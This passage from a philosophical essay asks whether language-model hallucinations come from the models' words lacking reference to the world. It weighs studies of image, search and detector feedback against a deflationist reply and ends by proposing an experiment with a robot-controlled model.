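Guo and colleagues then added a simulated result from an object detector, which correctly reported that it had not found the part. When the models received this result before answering, their scores changed by between −4 and +17 percentage points. Three models could also crop the pictures and adjust the contrast, which raised scores by about 4 points at most. Guo and colleagues conclude that the models are convinced the part is there. Multiple-choice answers can't show that, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose "hard to see" more than twice as often as "clearly visible" on the edited pictures. Guo and colleagues also chose the pictures to expose this weakness, so the scores are weak evidence of how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

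The images did help, however. Without the picture, a model would have no evidence that an airplane lacked engines and would almost always guess wrong. The models often used what the pictures showed, but their expectations about airplanes sometimes overrode it. A deflationist who thinks that pictures connect the word "engine" with engines has to accept that a model with this connection can still make false statements about engines, even with the airplane in view.

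On the image test in FACTS, models make both this kind of error and errors of simple ignorance. One model, describing a photograph of a mural, said the artist's name was in white letters inside the painting, when it was in black letters below. Another assigned a butterfly of the genus *Racta* to the wrong genus, a mistake that a person with perfect eyesight might also make. GPT-5 mini did best at avoiding contradictions, but the judge still flagged at least one in 35% of its answers. That figure is probably too high, since human annotators confirmed only 63% of the contradictions the judge flagged in a validation sample.

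None of these results shows whether learning from images makes a model more truthful about things it cannot see. A direct test would train two models on the same text, train one of them on images as well, and ask both the same closed-book questions. Commercial models differ in too many other ways to replace this test, but they do show that images alone are not enough to prevent hallucination. Gemini 3 Flash takes in images and still had a hallucination rate of 91% on AA-Omniscience.

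### Feedback from machines

Feedback can correct a model without changing what its words refer to. After the models had answered, Guo and colleagues also gave them the detector's result and let them answer again. Qwen 3.5 Plus rose from 48% to 74% on the edited pictures, while Gemini 3 Flash fell from 70% to 67%. If the word "engine" referred to nothing in Qwen's first answer, a message about a failed detection is very unlikely to have made it refer to engines in the second.

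Errors can persist without feedback. In HalluHard, nobody told the models when a citation was wrong, and 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in their first answers reappeared later in the conversation.

The programming experiments by Chacón Sartori gave models measurements from real computers. He describes language models as lacking "causal contact" with the things they write about, but in these experiments the models proposed changes to a running system and saw measurements of the results. Their explanations were still much less accurate when they were speeding up programs than when they were tuning the training of a neural network. He attributes the difference to how much the measurements revealed about the causes, and defines the shortfall as

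gap = 1 − I(O; C) / H(C),

where H(C) is the uncertainty about the causes C, and I(O; C) is how much of it the observations O remove. Suppose a program is slow for one of four equally likely reasons, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. A measurement that rules out two of them removes 1 bit, so the gap is 0.5. A measurement that identifies the reason reduces the gap to 0.

On this account, the models explained their results badly when the measurements contained too little information, even though both tasks connected them to a real machine. The tasks also differ in other ways that could affect the comparison. For example, training text may explain one task better. A human engineer with uninformative instruments would have the same problem, and nobody would conclude that the engineer's words had stopped referring to the machine.

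### "Only more tokens"

A deflationist can reject all of these tests as irrelevant. Search results reach the network as tokens, and software turns a picture into vectors before the network processes it. In either case the network is still relating vectors to one another. On this view, adding a search engine or a camera helps no more than giving a thicker Chinese dictionary to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary.

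This reply is partly right. Coelho Mollo and Millière also deny that images are enough to make a model's words refer. And if access to search and images did not change what the models' words refer to, the experiment did not test whether reference prevents hallucination, so the errors that remained are no evidence that it doesn't.

But the reply makes the improvements harder to explain. Opus 4.5's average error rate on HalluHard fell from 60% without search to 30% with it. If search results are only more tokens, the model's words referred to nothing in either case, so missing reference alone cannot have produced the errors that disappeared. The deflationist can say that reference would remove the remaining errors, but then has to describe a kind of access that would provide it.

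If nothing could count as added contact, no result could support or undermine the claim that missing contact causes hallucination, because nobody could compare a model that has contact with one that lacks it. The reply may also imply that people lack contact with the world, since human eyes send the brain only nerve impulses. A deflationist needs to explain why those impulses connect a person with an airplane when a camera's signals do not connect a model with it.

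One possible answer is that people handle things, act on them and live with the results. This answer would make the claim testable again. Researchers could have a language model control a robot that works with lead samples for a year, and train a copy of the model on written records of everything the robot sensed and did. They could then ask both models questions that the work had not covered, such as where the Romans mined lead. A deflationist who thinks missing reference causes hallucination should expect the model that controlled the robot to invent fewer mines than the copy.
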